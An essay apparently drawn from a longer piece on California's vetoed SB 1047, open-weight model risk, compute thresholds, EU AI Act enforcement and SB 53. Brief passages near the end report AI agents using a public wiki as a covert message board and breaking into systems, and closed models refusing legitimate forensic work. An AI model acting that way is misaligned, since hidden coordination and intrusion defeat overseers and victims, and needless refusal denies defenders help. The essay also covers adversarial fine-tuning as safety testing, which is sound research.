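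Some accounts of the bill missed that the duty to take reasonable care covered derivatives outside the developer's control. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described developers as liable for models "they directly control". That limit applied to the shutdown duty and the duty to report incidents involving derivatives.

The definition of a derivative also seems to contain a drafting error. It included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million, which, read literally, left out the cheap fine-tuning that critics worried about most. Developers could not have relied on this gap, because the protocol had to address fine-tuning of any size, and a court could still have found that releasing the original model "materially enabled" the harm.

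Other amendments lightened the duty on developers. Developers no longer had to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety, only to take "reasonable care", as TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported. According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the earlier text banned release if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause or enable critical harm. The final text banned it only if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "will" cause or "materially" enable such harm.

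The bill did not require proof of safety, so Howard's argument that no open model could ever comply does not hold against this wording. A developer could fine-tune its own model as an attacker would and, if the model gave little help with weapons or cyberattacks, record the tests and release it. If the model gave serious help and no safeguard would survive fine-tuning, the bill would probably have forbidden release, as its supporters intended.

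The chilling argument is strongest for models between those two cases. Understanding AI compared them to trucks, which are useful even though a few people turn them into bombs, and doubted whether Meta could defend itself by pointing to a model's benefits. American courts often weigh how useful an activity is when they decide whether a risk was unreasonable, so the defence might have worked, but Meta could not have known that in advance. Under the bill, courts assessing reasonable care were also to compare a developer's protocol with those of companies that had comparably powerful models. This was awkward for open developers because most of those companies kept their weights private and could monitor use. The state's own guidance was not due until January 2027, a year after penalties could begin.

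Developers would also have had to take reasonable care that harmful acts could be traced to their models "to the extent reasonably possible", though little tracing is possible once strangers hold the weights. They would have had to file a yearly statement of compliance for as long as a model remained in public use. This duty would have lasted longer for open models, because a company can retire a hosted model, but published weights may stay in use indefinitely. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley judged that the amendments had reduced the harm to open source but left a significant burden.

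### Thresholds that might drift

Critics also feared that the bill would reach more developers each year. The version the Senate passed in May covered models that performed as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024, however little computing power they used. As training methods improved, small developers would eventually have reached that level. While the bill was in the Assembly, Wiener removed the performance test and added the $100 million condition.

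A state agency could still have changed the compute thresholds from 2027, but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. That limit would have protected start-ups. The bill counted the cost of computing for a single model, not a company's total funding, so Andreessen Horowitz's objection that many start-ups had raised more than $100 million did not show that the bill would cover them.

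The cost condition would have exempted more capable models over time. If the price of computing halved, 10^26 FLOP would cost $50 million, and a developer could use twice as much computing before the bill applied. Understanding AI suggested that this might make the law ineffective. The effect was therefore a better argument for people who thought the bill too weak, unless spending on training rose faster than prices fell, as most people in the industry expected in 2024.

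### Perjury and the new agency

Until August, the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Ng asked how a team could swear to the harms its model might cause when leading researchers disagreed about them. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying and that an honest mistake is not a crime. He was right about the law, but his reply probably did little to reassure an engineer asked to sign. The August amendments replaced the certificate with an ordinary statement to the attorney general.

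They also abolished the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that could have charged developers fees. Ng had expected lobbyists to capture it. The existing Government Operations Agency took over its rule-making, but a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community, had to approve the rules. The risk of lobbying remained, but the board could not charge fees or lower the dollar thresholds.

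### The veto

On 17 September, at a Salesforce conference in San Francisco, Governor Newsom said he was concerned about the bill's chilling effect, particularly on the open-source community. He vetoed the bill twelve days later. His veto message does not mention open source, published weights or liability for what other people do with a model.

Newsom (2024) gave other reasons for his veto in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, but agreed with Wiener that California could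 not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's veto message comes closest to the chilling argument in its warning about curtailing innovation. Its complaint about high-risk settings also resembles Howard's and Ng's case for regulating uses. But addressing its complaint about smaller models would require a law that covered more developers, including many open-weight developers that the bill did not cover. Newsom may still have had open source in mind, given his remark in September, but the message is not enough to show that the chilling argument decided the veto.

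Senator Wiener objected in a statement that the veto left the companies building the most powerful models with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Newsom announced that Li and other researchers would help the state work on its next approach.

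## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence since 2024 shows

### Does training compute pick out the dangerous models?

Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. The bill's supporters expected the worst dangers to appear first in the largest general models. If Newsom was right, there should be dangerous small, specialised models that fall below any compute threshold.

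ESM3, a model for designing proteins, is a good test of Newsom's view. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, has published the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, and keeps the larger two on its own servers behind safety filters. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

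They also concluded that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. The Act's safety duties apply only to general-purpose models, and ESM3 does not meet the Commission's test for those because it generates proteins, not language, images or video. Yet the Act's criteria for designating systemic-risk models mention biological sequences, so its drafters seem to have had biology in mind.

Qureshi and colleagues give the open version's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but that figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. With the 771 billion training tokens they report, the Commission's formula gives a much lower number for the open one:

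6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The downloadable version of ESM3 used about 15 times less training compute than the 10^23 FLOP threshold for a general-purpose model, 1,500 times less than the systemic-risk threshold, and 15,000 times less than SB 1047's threshold. The correction strengthens Newsom's point but weakens one of the paper's proposed remedies, because the downloadable version would still fall below the general-purpose threshold if the guidelines dropped their language requirement. The Commission could instead make an exception, treat ESM3 as general-purpose and then designate it as posing systemic risk, which Qureshi and colleagues consider the easiest short-term remedy. Amending the Act to allow designation of any dangerous model would be more robust but slower.

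The evidence for a gap in the law is stronger than the evidence of danger. The ratings of the seven steps are subjective and based on ESM3's documentation, not on experiments. Other researchers doubt that today's biological tools add much to real-world risk. EvolutionaryScale also removed viral and other sequences of concern from the open version's training data.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another problem for compute thresholds. Under its guidelines, the European Commission counts the computing used to generate private training data but not the computing used to train the stronger model. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, generates a trillion tokens of private training data. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion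 tokens, including that data, takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model's total is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU threshold, although some of its ability comes from a model trained with five times that threshold.

Counting the computing used to train the stronger model would be too crude, because it would put a small phone model in the same class as the much larger model it was distilled from. But excluding it matters in practice. In July 2026 a White House official said that Moonshot AI had distilled its open-weight Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). A developer that distils a competitor's closed model may not know that model's size, so it can't reliably estimate the computing it is supposed to count.

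The EU threshold is also outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which it can do without a new act of Parliament, but it had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would restore the paperwork exemption to an openly licensed model with Llama 3.1 405B's training compute, but would also remove the automatic duty to assess that model's risks.

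The supporters' expectation has held up better for general models. The laboratory incidents that alarmed EU officials in 2026 involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which general models to examine first, but low compute is weak evidence that a specialised or distilled model is safe.

### Can a developer assess and reduce risk before publishing weights?

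Howard argued that a developer can't show a model is safe before release because anyone can retrain it afterwards. Supporters of SB 1047 thought a developer could test for the risks of retraining by altering the model before releasing it.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since 2019, it trained versions of them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that these versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI cited these results in its decision to release the models.

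The experiment answers part of Howard's argument, since a developer can estimate what a skilled attacker could make of its model. OpenAI was judging its own product, although outside experts reviewed the method. It also did more than either law would have required. OpenAI reported that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. With the chip speed and 50 percent utilisation that the Commission assumes in its own examples, that comes to:

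(2.1 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The model was certainly far below California's threshold, and it was well below the EU's unless OpenAI used a great deal of private synthetic data.

The result was reassuring partly because gpt-oss was not among the most capable models. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had started treating its closed ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology as a precaution. Anthropic had tightened safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May for similar reasons. Both companies relied heavily on protections that work only while the developer hosts the model. The leading open-weight models of December 2026 are about three months behind the best closed ones, so they are probably more capable overall than those 2025 systems, and the same test could now produce a much less reassuring result.

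Comparing each new model with existing open ones can also let the total risk keep rising, because every developer can pass the test by adding only a little to what is already available.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for several 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the training compute and did not noticeably reduce unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood.

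This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can keep working after a model is published, but the models were small and the study covered only biology. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering out knowledge useful for cyberattacks will probably be harder, because much of it is ordinary programming.

By July 2026, researchers at Anthropic and AE Studio were working on modular training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it a promising way to make open-weight models safer, but he still considered guardrails very difficult to apply to such models. A developer can therefore learn a good deal before release and reduce some risks, but it may find a danger that it can't remove.

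### Have legal duties reduced open release?

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that developers facing legal risk would stop publishing models. Supporters expected most releases to continue and thought the law would stop only those that should be stopped.

Open releases continued after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. OpenAI published gpt-oss three days later, and xAI released Grok 2's weights that month. In September, a group of Swiss public institutions released Apertus, designed with the Act's transparency rules in mind. Mistral published Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, when Chinese open-weight models were gaining wider adoption overseas, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026).

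This evidence rules out a general collapse in open release, but not a smaller effect, because nobody can count the models that developers decided to keep private. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, so developers have had little time to learn what fines they would face for breaking the rules.

Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people living in the EU and companies based there. Tencent excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the licences for several of its Hunyuan models. These exclusions are evidence that law affects open release, but the law responsible is not necessarily the AI Act. When Meta announced in 2024 that it would withhold multimodal models from the EU, the dispute was mainly about data protection. The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, so Tencent must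 have had other concerns there.

Excluding the EU can also shift a developer's obligations to another company. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly keeps its model off the EU market, the European Commission treats a company that brings the model there inside a product as the model's provider.

Some companies that have published model weights signed the code of practice, and others did not. Mistral, IBM and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included none of the leading Chinese developers, who continued to publish weights. Signing is voluntary, so a refusal is not evidence that a company has broken the law.

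The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that they went to more than 30 providers, mostly companies not already in informal contact with the office. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. The code's drafters had expected only five to 15 companies to have systemic-risk models, so many of the recipients probably make smaller ones. Open-source developers may well be among the recipients, since the exemption does not cover copyright, but the Commission has not published the names.

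The European Commission has announced no fine, restriction or recall against an open-weight developer. The providers it has publicly questioned about safety incidents are OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

Commercial motives explain much of what developers have done. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. OpenAI released gpt-oss about six months later, despite the EU's new rules. Meta moved the other way in July 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it would need to be careful about what it open-sourced, citing new safety concerns. SB 1047 can't have caused this, because Newsom had vetoed it ten months earlier.

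The EU evidence does not settle the argument over SB 1047. It concerns paperwork, risk assessments and fines, while opponents of the California bill mainly feared being sued over what other people did with their models. That fear was never tested because the bill was vetoed.

### Is disclosure enough without liability?

On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill also by Wiener. That December, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law. The RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

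| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Financial threshold | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes, public | Yes, public |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
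| Ban on release if unreasonable risk remains | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of compute cost, then 30 percent, plus possible damages | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 also kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections but dropped the shutdown requirement and the duty to take reasonable care. It does not exempt open-weight models, so a large developer that publishes weights must release the same report on its risk assessments as one that sells access to a hosted model. The developer can meet this requirement without controlling other people's copies of the model, and the security provisions cover only weights it has not released. Most of the provisions that worried open-source developers in 2024 are therefore gone.

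The revenue test protects universities and start-ups, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory with few sales from the main duties, however capable its model. SB 53 is less clear about small teams that fine-tune a very large open model. Because it counts the original training as well as later modifications, it could be read as making such a team a "frontier developer" with some basic reporting duties. New York's legislature at first went further on distillation. The June 2025 version of its bill covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million to produce.

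Supporters of disclosure expect developers to behave better when outsiders can compare their promises with their conduct. SB 53 lets the attorney general penalise a large developer that breaks its own published safety plan. But because the company writes the plan, it could disclose a serious risk, publish the weights anyway and comply with the law. Victims could still sue under ordinary tort law, perhaps using the company's report as evidence, but only after they had been harmed.

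Europe's experience with incident reports in 2026 gives the sceptics some support. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report but would not say when it arrived. OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to an account that Cornelißen cites. If regulators struggle to establish what happened on a company's own servers, incident reports will be even less informative about open-weight models, whose developers may never learn of an incident.

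Three European policy groups and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders in November to build the capacity to check developers' claims about training compute and test results. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

In the United States, Kimi K3 had by then shifted the argument from liability to bans. The model came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered action against Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded on 24 July 2026 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 initial signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, and OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, according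 to Microsoft's count in EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still argue that restrictions would be a mistake, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and a few closed models would be single points of failure. That month, Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help contain a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because leading American closed models refused to process the forensic data, according to ComplexDiscovery. The case shows that open models can help defenders, but not that they help defenders more than attackers overall.

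Amodei made that objection in Anthropic's reply three days after the letter. He opposed a ban, which he thought would not stop criminals, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he rejected the assumption that wide access favours defenders. In biology, he argued, an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to assess the risk of each one.

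White House adviser David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its closed-model business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the debate, as do the chip makers and cloud companies among the signatories, which gain when more people run their own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restricting access could favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

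Amodei's reply is strongest on points that are not the letter's main concern. The signatories argue mainly against prohibition and premature restrictions, and they praise rigorous evaluation, so many of them could accept a testing requirement for the most capable models. It would be harder to agree on what should happen when a model fails. SB 1047 would have barred the model's release if an unreasonable risk remained, whereas SB 53 requires a large developer only to disclose its assessment and follow its own plan. Amodei's proposal does not specify who could stop the developer from publishing the model.
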